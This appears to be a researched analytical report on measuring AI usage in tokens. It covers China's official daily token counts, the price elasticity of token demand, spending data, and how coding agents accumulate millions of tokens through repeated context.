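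Counts of large customers are also hard to compare. Tunguz contrasts nearly 350 Google customers that each used more than 100 billion tokens with more than 250 Microsoft customers that were each on course to use more than a trillion in a year. He concludes that Microsoft's threshold is ten times higher, but the Google statement he quotes gives no time period. If it referred to a single month, Google's threshold would be equivalent to 1.2 trillion tokens a year, almost the same as Microsoft's.

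In June 2026, Sam Altman said that the average person worldwide now used about 100,000 tokens a month (The American Bazaar, 2026). For a population of 8.2 billion, that comes to 820 trillion tokens. But Google's total was almost four times as large, and the Google and OpenAI APIs together came to nearly 1.5 quadrillion. Altman may have been counting only some kinds of token, such as output, or giving a rough guess. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that he also said the heaviest user at OpenAI uses 100 billion tokens a month, which is a million times his estimate of the average.

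## China's official daily token count

China's government publishes a token count for the whole country. The latest figure, for June 2026, is over 500 trillion tokens a day, or about 15 quadrillion a month. This is nearly five times the total Google announced in May. Officials have explained very little about how they calculate the figure.

### How tokens became an official indicator

Most of the figures come from China's data policy agency, the National Data Administration. In August 2025 its head, Liu Liehong, told a State Council press conference that China was processing over 30 trillion tokens a day by the middle of the year, up from 100 billion in early 2024, TechNode reported. In March 2026 Liu put the daily figure at 140 trillion and introduced an official Chinese word for token, *ciyuan* (词元). *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026) quotes him as saying tokens were now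 "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand". The National Bureau of Statistics cited the 140 trillion figure in April, according to a headline listed in *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026), from the business news site 每经网.

According to *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* (Zhu, 2026), Liu argued that tokens can be measured, priced and traded, and that the increase shows a more competitive AI industry and a growing supply of datasets. *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, goes a little further and describes tokens as "a key indicator of AI adoption".

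English-language coverage often describes the figure as "token calls", which is misleading because the figure counts the tokens that models process, not requests. If it counted requests, people in China would be making an average of about 350,000 each per day.

### The published series

| Date | Tokens per day (trillions) | Average monthly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.1 | |
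| Early 2025 | just over 1 | 21% |
| End of June 2025 | over 30 | 76% |
| End of 2025 | 100 | 22% |
| March 2026 | over 140 | 12% |
| June 2026 | over 500 | 53% |

Officials at a summit in Fuzhou gave the figure for early 2025 (Fujian provincial government, 2026). Growth has been uneven, slowing to 12% a month in early 2026 and then jumping to 53%.

The source of the last figure is less clear. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reported it in late August without saying who compiled it. In October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, also put June's consumption at about 500 trillion a day. A Tencent executive dated the figure to July, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026). Xinhua's report on a big-data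 fair in late August, *“词元”何以成数博会热词* (向 and 高, 2026), still used March's figure of 140 trillion. The March and June figures may therefore come from different compilers using different methods.

There seems to be no later figure. On November 17, 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still gave "over 500 trillion" as the latest data, citing state television. Liu spoke about tokens at a computing conference three days later, but the published account of the speech contains no new total.

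### What is known about the method

Officials have announced these figures without saying which companies report or what those companies count. Part of the data probably comes from the national data survey. The data administration (国家数据局) wrote the survey's rules, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), and the National Bureau of Statistics approved them. The rules cite a law that requires respondents to answer truthfully, completely and on time. The round for 2024 collected 14,400 valid responses from nearly every industry and added indicators on AI, according to the survey team's report (全国数据资源统计调查工作组, *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*).

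The next survey report, released in April 2026, gave a token total for all of 2025. But an annual survey can't have produced the March 2026 figure, which Liu announced before the month was over. The agency must have had quicker reports from large companies, or made an estimate.

Companies also had no common standard for counting. Several guests at the August fair, including Wei Tao, a vice president of Ant Group, said that standards for metering and pricing tokens were not yet uniform. 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026) reports that Liu still listed these standards as work to be done in November. Unless the data administration gave companies its own instructions, each may have decided for itself whether to include cached input, for example. Leaving out cached tokens would reduce the count in the earlier example bill of 5,800 tokens by about a third.

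The total probably includes companies' own products. Yang found that traffic on China's cloud platforms fell far short of the 140 trillion. In April, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, disclosed that its Doubao model alone was processing over 120 trillion tokens a day, which closed the gap. Yang attributes most of Doubao's tokens to AI-generated video, which can take tens of millions of tokens per clip. At 30 million each, four million videos a day would account for 120 trillion.

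Resale could inflate the total. A data company in Guizhou that sells access to other developers' models saw its traffic grow from under 3 billion tokens a day in January to nearly 12 billion in April. If both the company and the model developers report those tokens, the total counts them twice. If a third of the country's traffic passed through a reseller and was counted twice, 375 trillion tokens would be reported as 500 trillion.

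The count may or may not include foreign users, because "domestic" use could mean requests from people in China or anything that Chinese companies process. The difference is small for OpenRouter's traffic, since Chinese models there handled about 16 trillion tokens a day in late November, or 3% of 500 trillion. The definition could matter more for a company like MiniMax, which earned 70% of its 2025 revenue abroad. It is also unclear whether the count covers models that companies run on their own machines, which Yang says are spreading quickly in insurance, manufacturing and government.

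A breakdown by company would settle some of this, but the law also forbids publishing survey data that identify a respondent. ByteDance is so large that even a breakdown by type of use might reveal its data.

### Two figures that do not fit

*指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿* (刘 and 刘, 2026), a report for state television, gives a total of about 21,100 trillion tokens for 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the daily figures. If daily use rose in a straight line from 1 trillion to 30 trillion in the first half of the year, and then to 100 trillion in the second, the total for the year would be only about 14,800 trillion.

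For the annual total to reach 21,100 trillion tokens, daily use in the second half of the year would have had to average about 99 trillion. That would require use to triple almost immediately after June and then stay flat until December. More likely, the annual total covers more than the June figure did.

The second discrepancy is in CAICT's October report, which 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿* (2026) summarizes. CAICT describes June's 500 trillion as nearly four times the December 2025 level, which implies slightly more than 125 trillion for December, compared with the official 100 trillion. With the higher base, growth from December to March would be at most 12% rather than 40%. Both discrepancies suggest that the early daily figures were too low or that later compilers counted more.

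### From 140 to 500 trillion in one quarter

The count rose about 3.6-fold between March and June 2026. Some of this is certainly real growth, and industry representatives point to the spread of agents as a cause. Zhou Zhifeng, a partner at the venture capital firm Qiming, said in Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) that coding and agents use tokens on a different scale from the chat applications of earlier years.

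MiniMax processed 20 times as many tokens in July as in January. Its annualized revenue rose from about $150 million in February to over $800 million in August, so customers were paying for at least part of the growth. At the Guizhou reseller, orders and tokens both roughly quadrupled between January and April, so the growth came from more orders rather than more tokens per order.

Falling prices are an unlikely cause. According to CAICT, the average price of Chinese models, adjusted to a common basis, roughly doubled from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. Other things being equal, this increase should have reduced the number of tokens bought.

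ByteDance's figures suggest that coverage changed too. By August the company's published count was 180 trillion tokens a day, up from 120 trillion in April. Suppose the national totals include all of its tokens, and that the two company figures roughly match March and June:

| Tokens per day (trillions) | March 2026 | June 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | 140 | 500 | 3.6-fold |
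| ByteDance | 120 | 180 | 1.5-fold |
| Everyone else | 20 | 320 | 16-fold |

The other providers include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and the telecom operators. It is hard to believe that together they processed only 20 trillion tokens a day in March, or that their usage grew 16-fold in three months. Even if ByteDance processed only 100 trillion tokens a day in March, the others' usage would still have grown eightfold. The March total probably left out much of the usage that the June total included, or covered only part of ByteDance's usage.

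Computing capacity for AI at China's eight national hubs, which hold nearly 90% of the country's total, rose 54% in the first half of 2026, while the official token count rose fivefold. Each unit of capacity would therefore have been processing about 3.2 times as many tokens. Better software could explain part of this increase. One system that separates reading a request from writing the reply handles 75% more requests on the same machines. Smaller models, more cached input and fewer idle machines could also have contributed.

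Electricity use gives some idea of which kinds of token the count includes. In mid-September, the industry association reported that internet data services in China had used over 60 billion kilowatt-hours so far in 2026, or roughly 250 million a day. Based on the range that Litowitz and colleagues estimate for energy use per output token, 500 trillion output tokens a day would take between 50 million and a billion kilowatt-hours. The upper figure is four times what the whole sector used. So unless much of the processing happens in data centers outside this category, most of the 500 trillion must be tokens that take little energy to process, such as input, cached tokens or the output of small models.

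### ByteDance's 180 trillion and Google's 107 trillion

*Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), has the most careful discussion of these definitions. It compares ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens a day with two Google figures for May 2026. Google's total across all its products was 3.2 quadrillion for the month, or 107 trillion a day, while its API count was about 28 trillion a day. The broad definition thus gives a count nearly four times as high as the narrow one for the same company.

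ByteDance's lead over Google depends on which Google count is used. ByteDance's total is more than six times Google's API count, but only about 1.7 times Google's broad total. Huxiu considers the broad comparison fairer if ByteDance's figure also includes its own products, but what ByteDance counts is uncertain. Google's total is also from May and had probably grown by the time ByteDance reached 180 trillion.

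The article also warns against dividing 180 by 500 to conclude that ByteDance accounts for 36% of the country's tokens, because the national figure may use yet another definition.

The companies rank very differently by revenue. By the end of July, ByteDance's model business had annualized revenue of about $4 billion, compared with over $40 billion at OpenAI and about $65 billion at Anthropic. ByteDance's revenue works out to about 6 cents per million tokens. OpenAI's works out to about $5, some 80 times as much, based on the 22 trillion tokens a day that its API processed in the spring.

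That ratio is inflated because OpenAI's revenue includes ChatGPT subscriptions, while its API count leaves out ChatGPT's tokens. If OpenAI's broad total were four times its API count, as Google's is, the gap would shrink to about twentyfold. Prices explain part of the remaining gap. CAICT puts the average price of typical foreign models released in 2026 at 117.8 yuan, nearly nine times the Chinese average. Much of the use of ByteDance's consumer products also probably brings in little or no revenue per token.

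Huxiu adds a technical explanation, which is that a data center can't maximize both how fast it answers each user and how many tokens it processes in total. American companies may favor speed, for which customers pay more, while Chinese companies favor volume at low prices. If so, token counts make China's AI industry look larger relative to America's than revenue or computing capacity does.

### More than the estimated world total

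Borri and colleagues estimated that the world consumed 5 to 7 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026. China's figure for June is 15 quadrillion, two to three times as much, and a month of growth can't explain the gap. China's March figure of 140 trillion a day comes to 4.2 quadrillion a month. Adding Google's 3.2 quadrillion gives 7.4 quadrillion, which is above the top of the range without counting OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Either the world estimate leaves out much of China's use, or the Chinese total includes things that the estimate does not.

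Any claimed share of the global total is therefore unreliable. OpenRouter's share, for example, falls from 2% to about 0.5% if the denominator is just the Chinese and Google totals combined. China's share is just as uncertain. It would be roughly 70% if the 5 to 7 quadrillion tokens covered only the rest of the world. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish totals that include their consumer apps, so this would compare a broad count for China with a partly narrow one for everyone else.

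Moving a model between platforms also makes it harder to assign tokens to countries. The developer of Kimi, a Chinese model, has been trying to reach foreign customers through Amazon's cloud in return for a share of the revenue. A token Kimi generates for a German company on an American server could reasonably be counted as Chinese, German or American.

### The case for a national count

The officials are right that AI use in China has grown enormously. June's daily token count is 5,000 times that of early 2024. Suppose a broader definition raised the count fourfold, like the gap between Google's two counts, and the average request now uses 17 times as many tokens, like the jump between two versions of one Google model. The number of requests would still have grown more than 70-fold.

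A government can also collect data that no marketplace or single company has. It can require competitors to report, and it can include consumer apps and in-house systems, which OpenRouter's data doesn't cover. A monthly count with a fixed definition would help in planning data centers and power supply, and it would be available much sooner than annual survey results. Common metering standards would also help buyers compare prices.

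The count is a much weaker indicator of adoption. 500 trillion tokens a day is about 360,000 for each of China's 1.4 billion people. According to 向 and 高, a hotel that installs an AI agent to adjust room prices and do other routine work uses hundreds of thousands of tokens a day. The average person in China doesn't use as much AI as a hotel, so a large part of the total must come from automated systems, video and other heavy uses. The industry ministry's figure that over 30% of larger manufacturers use AI is a more direct measure of how widely AI has spread. Liu's conclusion about datasets doesn't follow from the count either, because models can process more requests without anyone producing more training data.

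Using the count as a target could make it less reliable. According to 新华网's *“小词元”丈量发展大空间* (2026), local governments now offer small firms token vouchers and token loans, and Beijing is working on a system that grades "token factories" (businesses that sell model processing) partly on how fast they process tokens. Yang warns that rewarding consumption encourages waste, such as negotiation bots on shopping platforms that use many tokens haggling with each other without doing any real business.

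## API prices and the number of tokens bought

When an AI company lowers its API prices, its existing customers may send longer documents, raise the effort setting or give a model work that was too expensive before. The token count then rises even if nobody new uses AI. The token vouchers that Chinese local governments give small firms work like a price cut, because a firm can buy more tokens with the same money.

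### How much a price cut adds

Economists describe the size of this response with the price elasticity of demand:

elasticity = percentage change in tokens bought ÷ percentage change in price

It is normally negative, because people buy more when the price falls. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 1% price cut raises the number of tokens by about 0.5%. For large changes it is easier to work with ratios. If the elasticity is the same at every price,

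new tokens ÷ old tokens = (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity

Spending is the price times the number of tokens. After a tenfold price cut, the results are:

| Elasticity | Tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.2 times as many | falls by 68% |
| −1 | 10 times as many | stays level |
| −1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, an effect now called the Jevons paradox. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who sees the same effect in AI. Slok argues that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and automating more work, so their total spending rises.

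For a price cut alone to have this effect, the elasticity must be more negative than −1. The same threshold applies to computing. If a new technique cuts both the price of a token and the computing needed to produce it by 90%, total computing rises only if people buy more than ten times as many tokens. Tokens rise in every row of the table, so a rising token count is not evidence of a Jevons paradox.

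### Estimates from competing hosts

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, use OpenRouter's public figures, which they collected from its website and the Internet Archive, and records of how firms use models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Azure records show that about half of firms use only one model in a given month. The elasticity estimates use only the OpenRouter data.

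Simple comparisons of price and use are misleading mainly because better models cost more and also attract more use, which makes buyers look indifferent to price. Aubakirova and colleagues made such a comparison of models on OpenRouter. According to BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, they found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06.

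Demirer and colleagues instead compare companies that host the same open-weight model. These hosts charge different prices, change them, and enter and leave the market. This comparison doesn't work for closed models, because nearly all their hosts charge the same price. The data consist of 32,539 observations, each giving the number of tokens one host processed for one model on one day.

They estimate the elasticity in three ways, always controlling for the host's speed, its delay before replying and the longest request it accepts. Comparing all hosts and models on the same day gives −0.55, but this estimate still mixes the effects of price and quality. Comparing only hosts of the same model gives −1.08. The third estimate is −1.11 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.7 to −1.5), after also removing lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity.

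An elasticity of −1.11 is just past the Jevons threshold of −1, but it applies to a single host. If one host cuts its price by 10% and processes 11% more tokens, many of the extra tokens would otherwise have gone to other hosts, so the market total rises by much less. Demirer and colleagues reason that the elasticity of the whole market must be substantially smaller in magnitude, and conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run.

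Demirer and colleagues call the estimates preliminary. OpenRouter's software often chooses the host for the customer, partly by price, so some of the measured price sensitivity comes from the software's choices. The data are also poorly suited to detecting slow responses. An elasticity near −1 is weak for competing sellers of an identical product, which suggests that many customers don't react to a price change within days. Demirer and colleagues accept that falling prices could raise use a great deal over several years, as firms decide whether to build AI into their products.

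Zhang and colleagues estimate how a model's price affects its share of tokens, and their results depend heavily on the method. Comparing models with similar capabilities gives an elasticity of about −0.7, and following models whose price changed gives about −0.9. The profit margins of AI developers imply a figure closer to −2, because a company whose customers barely reacted to price would charge more. These estimates include switching between models, so they don't measure how total token use across the market responds to price.

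### A discount on two OpenAI models

From July 27 to August 14, 2026, OpenAI offered OpenRouter's customers two new models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, at half price. On July 30 it also cut the models' list prices, by 20% for Terra and about 80% for Luna. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) attributes the list price cuts to more efficient systems and to pressure from cheap Chinese models. From July 30 to August 14, OpenRouter's customers therefore paid 60% less than the original list price for Terra and about 90% less for Luna.

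OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that after discounts, daily tokens rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. A third model, Sol, launched the same day but had no discount at first, and its tokens rose only 1.1-fold. These figures imply price elasticities of about −1.9 for Terra and −1.1 for Luna, and spending on both rose.

The effect on the whole market depends on whether customers used more AI or only switched models. OpenRouter says roughly three quarters of the share gained by Terra and Luna came from other companies. But shares add up to 100%, so other companies can lose share without losing tokens. Terra and Luna went from 0.7% to 7.8% of the platform's tokens. If all of this growth had been additional use and nothing else had changed, other companies' share would have fallen by 6.6 percentage points. It actually fell by 5.3 points, and those companies'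 token counts rose slightly.

So the discounts may have added to total use, but the data don't show whether they did. At OpenRouter's long-run pace of doubling every ten weeks, its total would have grown by about 20% between the middle of the comparison period and the middle of the discount period. That increase is larger than the two models' entire volume.

When the half-price offer ended, the price of both models doubled to the reduced list price. Over the next six days, customers used 38% more Terra and Luna tokens per day than during the offer. In a post about the study, OpenRouter said this was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. Only 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models during the offer used them again in those six days, although some of the others may have come back later.

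### Half the price and 4.5 times the tokens

The consulting firm Bain found that the cost of tokens fell by half between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number consumed "grew by 4.5 times". Rogelberg reports this as 450% growth, which would mean 5.5 times as many tokens. If Bain meant 4.5 times as many, consumption grew by 350% and spending rose to 2.25 times its earlier level.

Naive calculations from these numbers give an elasticity of −7 (350% divided by −50%) or −2.2 (using the formula for large changes). Both imply a much stronger response to price than Demirer and colleagues estimate.

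But an elasticity describes how buyers respond to a price change when everything else stays the same, and in 2025 a great deal else changed. The growth in tokens is really the product of two factors:

growth in tokens = (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity × growth from all other causes

Bain's figures supply the growth in tokens and the change in price, which leaves two unknowns in one equation. Many combinations fit equally well:

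| Assumed elasticity | Growth from the halved price | Growth from all other causes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| −1 | 2-fold | 2.25-fold |
| −1.5 | 2.8-fold | 1.6-fold |

Bain names several other causes. Companies move to the newest models instead of saving money with older ones, agents use more tokens per request, and teams that try agents find more work for them. The last may be partly a response to lower prices, but it could also happen because the models improved. New customers would add tokens too.

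Monthly figures show how unreliable this kind of division is. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter. The table is based on Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) for May; *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) for June; and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) for July.

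| 2026 | Change in tokens | Change in average price | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | +20% | +19% | +1 |
| June | +29% | −2% | −16 |
| July | +59% | −14% | −3 |

The May figure would mean that customers buy more when prices rise. The July figure is misleading for another reason. Vercel calculates that the average price would have been flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. It fell because they sent more of their work to cheap models, so the fall was a result of their choices and can't also be the cause.

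It can be uncertain whether the average price even fell. *Jevons or Bust*, from Andreessen Horowitz's newsletter, uses OpenRouter data to argue that prices fell to about a third of their February 2025 level while tokens rose fivefold, though it notes that "eye-balling a chart isn't correlation". Demirer and colleagues find that average prices on the same platform were fairly stable in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. They could not see discounts for cached tokens, which may account for part of the difference between the two findings. If the average price was stable, it can't explain the growth in tokens.

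### The price of a given level of capability

The average price can stay stable while the price of a given level of capability falls a lot, because the models people buy keep getting better. Economists call the second kind of price quality-adjusted, as when they measure the price of light by brightness instead of by the candle. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

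Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year.

Zhang and colleagues find a slower decline of 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. They use a regression to estimate how much of a model's price reflects its capability, speed and other features, then track the price of a model with fixed features. They give more weight to heavily used models, whereas the cheapest model at a given level may have few users. Over the same period, the average price paid fell by only 17% a year, because customers kept moving to more capable models.

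Most of the decline in prices comes from new models. When Zhang and colleagues follow only models already on sale, weighted by use, prices rise by about 11% a year, because two popular models became more expensive after their introductory offers. A customer who stays with the same model may therefore see no price cut.

A quality-adjusted price also has to be matched with a quality-adjusted quantity. Spending in Bain's data rose 2.25-fold. If the price of a given capability fell 13-fold over the year, customers bought about 29 times as much capability. If it fell by 71%, they bought about eight times as much. The raw token count rose only 4.5-fold. Token counts and quality-adjusted quantities can even move in opposite directions. If a better model solves a problem at the first attempt and the old one took five, the customer gets the same result with fewer tokens.

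### Adding cheap and expensive tokens

According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), some tokens cost about 100 times as much as others. Prices paid also vary by task. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization (making websites rank higher in search results) and $0.17 for translation. A token total gives equal weight to tokens bought at either price.

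Suppose customers buy 10 trillion tokens from an expensive model at $5 per million and 10 trillion from a cheap one at 10 cents per million. A year later, they buy 8 trillion of the expensive tokens and 92 trillion of the cheap ones, at the same prices. The token count has risen fivefold, from 20 trillion to 100 trillion, while spending has fallen about 4%, from $51 million to $49.2 million.

Something similar happened on Vercel's gateway in May 2026, when DeepSeek's share of tokens jumped from under 1% to 17% but its share of spending stayed near 1%. In July, Anthropic processed 30% of tokens and received 65% of spending.

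Zhang and colleagues measure a model's success by its share of revenue. They multiply its input and output tokens by their prices, add the two, and divide by the total for all paid models. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of paid revenue while processing 47% of OpenRouter's tokens.

A single model's decline looks much the same whether it is measured in tokens or revenue, because a model's price rarely changes. The typical leading model lost about 91% of its token share between its fourth and fifty-second weeks on the platform, and about the same proportion of its revenue share. Weighting tokens by price matters much more when cheap and expensive models grow at different rates.

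Weighting tokens by price also introduces a bias. Demirer and colleagues find that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same measured intelligence, so a token from an open-weight model counts about an eighth as much as one from an equally capable closed model.

A price cut also makes use appear to shrink. Statisticians can avoid this by valuing tokens from before and after the cut at the same prices, as national accounts do for other goods. This is difficult when products change so quickly. In July 2026, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway came from models that had not been there six months earlier and so had no earlier price to use.

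### When the next token is free

Many people pay a flat monthly fee for AI, so an additional token costs them nothing until they reach a usage limit. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses 2 million tokens, an average of $10 per million. If the subscriber switches to an agent and uses 20 million, the average falls to $1 per million. In the data, a tenfold fall in price accompanies a tenfold rise in tokens, an apparent elasticity of exactly −1. But the fee never changed, so any increase in the subscriber's use would produce the same elasticity.

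Free offers raise token counts without adding spending. Companies sometimes test a model on OpenRouter under a code name before its release, as OpenAI did when it offered GPT-4.1 for free as "Optimus Alpha". Demirer and colleagues include these tests in their token counts but exclude free requests from parts of their analysis. Zhang and colleagues leave free versions out of their revenue shares.

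One of the largest tests took place in the summer of 2026, before the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash. According to Huxiu, the model processed more than 23 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in less than a week, about 20% of the platform's total. That equals 25% of the tokens processed by all other models, an increase that would take about three weeks at OpenRouter's long-run growth rate.

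Huxiu doesn't say whether customers paid for these tokens. The test may well have been free, like that of Optimus Alpha, but this is a guess. A free test would still show that Zhipu could handle a very large load, which the company says it did entirely on Chinese chips. It would show much less about demand, since some customers would probably have tried the model only because it was free, and others may have moved work from paid models for a few days.

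### What spending data reveal and hide

Spending shows that someone considered the tokens worth paying for, which a token count can't. Dividing spending by the number of tokens gives the average price, and a breakdown by model helps to explain why that price changed. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the business payments company Ramp, the average price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. The most advanced models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September, so part of the fall in price probably came from businesses switching to cheaper models.

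Spending can also fall while use rises. According to Bain, the telephone company AT&T was processing 8 billion tokens a day when it began sending many tasks to smaller, specialized models. The company reported that its costs fell by 90% while its throughput tripled.

Some published spending figures are also estimates. Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its figures don't reflect any discounts that large customers negotiate. If a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the cost appears as spending on hardware and electricity rather than on tokens.

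Spending also doesn't show how many people use AI. Bain reports that the top 5% of users in a company often consume more tokens than the other 95% combined. If those users doubled their use at the same prices, the company's token count and bill would both rise by more than half, even if nobody else used AI more.

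## Coding agents: why one task can use millions of tokens

A few people can use more tokens than everyone else in a company by running agents. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that fix bugs with ordinary conversations about code. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task, mostly because the model reads the same material over and over.

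### The agent loop

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The program that runs the agent, often called a scaffold, sends the model instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the programmer's request. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to search the code for a function name. The scaffold runs the search, adds the command and its result to the history, and sends the whole history back to the model. The model then calls a tool to open a file, the scaffold adds the file's contents to the history, and the loop continues until the model's reply marks the task as finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or money.

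The scaffold has to resend everything because most APIs are stateless, so the model receives only what is in the current request. Statelessness lets an application switch models in the middle of a task, as *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (Ding, Zhu and Liu, 2025) points out, but it also makes each call longer than the last.

Let B be the starting context in tokens, and let a be the number of tokens that each step adds, counting both the model's reply and the tool's result. The first call reads B tokens, the second B + a, the third B + 2a, and so on. Adding up n calls gives

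total input = nB + a·n(n−1)/2

because the numbers from 0 to n−1 add up to n(n−1)/2. Ding and colleagues give a general version in which each step can add a different amount. With a starting context of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more at each step, the totals are:

| Calls | Input to the last call | Total input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 28,000 | 190,000 |
| 50 | 108,000 | 2.95 million |
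| 100 | 208,000 | 10.9 million |

Going from 50 to 100 calls multiplies the total by 3.7. The middle column also shows how much distinct material the agent has read, so over 100 calls the model processes each token about 52 times on average. (Bai and colleagues call the growth exponential, but if each step adds a constant amount it is quadratic.)

Real agents also receive far more tokens than they produce, whereas in public collections of chatbot conversations, replies are 1.5 to 6 times as long as users' messages. When Ding and colleagues had agents look up the time, find a pizza shop and summarize news articles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received about 27,000 tokens per call and produced 271. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the software company JetBrains, the median call from engineers' agents sends the model about 400 times as many tokens as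 it gets back.

Larger projects take far more tokens. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 software projects that would each take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. The median attempt used 7.6 million tokens. A few extremely long attempts, the longest of which used 877 million, raised the mean to 27.2 million. Model output made up about 0.5% of all tokens.

### Caching cuts the cost but not the count

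Nearly all of this repeated input can come from a cache. In the 50-call example, only 108,000 tokens are new, and the other 2.84 million, or 96%, repeat earlier input. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the agent's input costs as much as 392,000 new tokens. That is 13% of the price without caching, ignoring any charge for storing the history, but the token count is still 2.95 million.

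Even at the lower price, cached tokens make up 72% of the input bill in this example. Bai and colleagues divided Claude Sonnet 4.5's work into five phases, from setup to final checks, and also found that cached input accounted for the largest share of both tokens and cost in every phase.

### Retries, trimming, reasoning and parallel agents

Under the formula, a failed step uses more tokens late in a task than early on. The 51st call reads 110,000 tokens whether or not it succeeds. If ten calls fail and the agent has to repeat them, a 50-call task becomes a 60-call task, and total input rises from 2.95 million to 4.14 million tokens, a 40% increase for 20% more calls. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes an agent that tried a failing edit on one file 183 times before it reached its cost limit. Even if each attempt had added 300 tokens to a starting context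 of 10,000, those calls would have read 6.8 million tokens.

An agent can use fewer tokens by doing more per call. If it requests two tool results at a time, the same work takes 25 calls that each add 4,000 tokens, and the total falls to 1.45 million.

Scaffolds can also trim the history. Suppose after 50 calls the model replaces everything since the starting context with a 5,000-token summary. The next 50 calls read 3.2 million tokens instead of nearly 8 million, though writing the summary takes one extra call. But the summary may omit something the agent needs, and the provider can no longer reuse its stored calculations for the part of the history that changed. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Weinberger and Hozez in which removing 38% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra steps to find and reread what was missing.

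Reasoning can raise or lower a task's total token use. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at each step and the scaffold keeps them in the history, 50 calls produce 50,000 more output tokens and read 1.2 million more input tokens. But better reasoning can also shorten the task. *SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) ran the same scaffold with a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and a larger model without built-in reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen wrote more per call but needed about 15 calls per problem, compared with 38 for Llama. It used about 76,000 tokens, compared with Llama's 431,000, and solved more of the problems.

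The effect of running agents in parallel depends on how they divide the work. Four agents that each make 25 of the 100 calls read 3.4 million tokens instead of 10.9 million, because none of them rereads the others' steps. In practice they also have to share what they find, which He and colleagues class separately as communication tokens. If each agent needs a starting context of 50,000 tokens for its part of the task, the total is 7.4 million. If all four attempt the whole task and the programmer keeps the best result, the total is 43.6 million. At the start of 2026 there was little evidence on which of these cases is typical, and *Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) described the resource consumption of multi-agent systems as poorly understood.

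### Three models on the same 69 problems

*The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) breaks down agents' tokens in unusual detail. Its test consists of 69 mathematical construction problems, such as building the largest possible network in which each point has at most four links and any two points are at most five links apart. Zhang let three models run code and search the web for up to two hours per problem. A score of 100 means a model's constructions are on average as good as the reference solutions.

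| All 69 problems | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens (millions) | 34.6 | 98.0 | at least 157.0 |
| Share of input cached | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| New input (millions) | 3.1 | 6.3 | about 7.3 |
| Output, including reasoning (millions) | 0.4 | 0.9 | at least 1.7 |
| Score | 143 | 119 | 180 |

The figures for Opus are minimums because one run stopped at its time limit before reporting its full usage.

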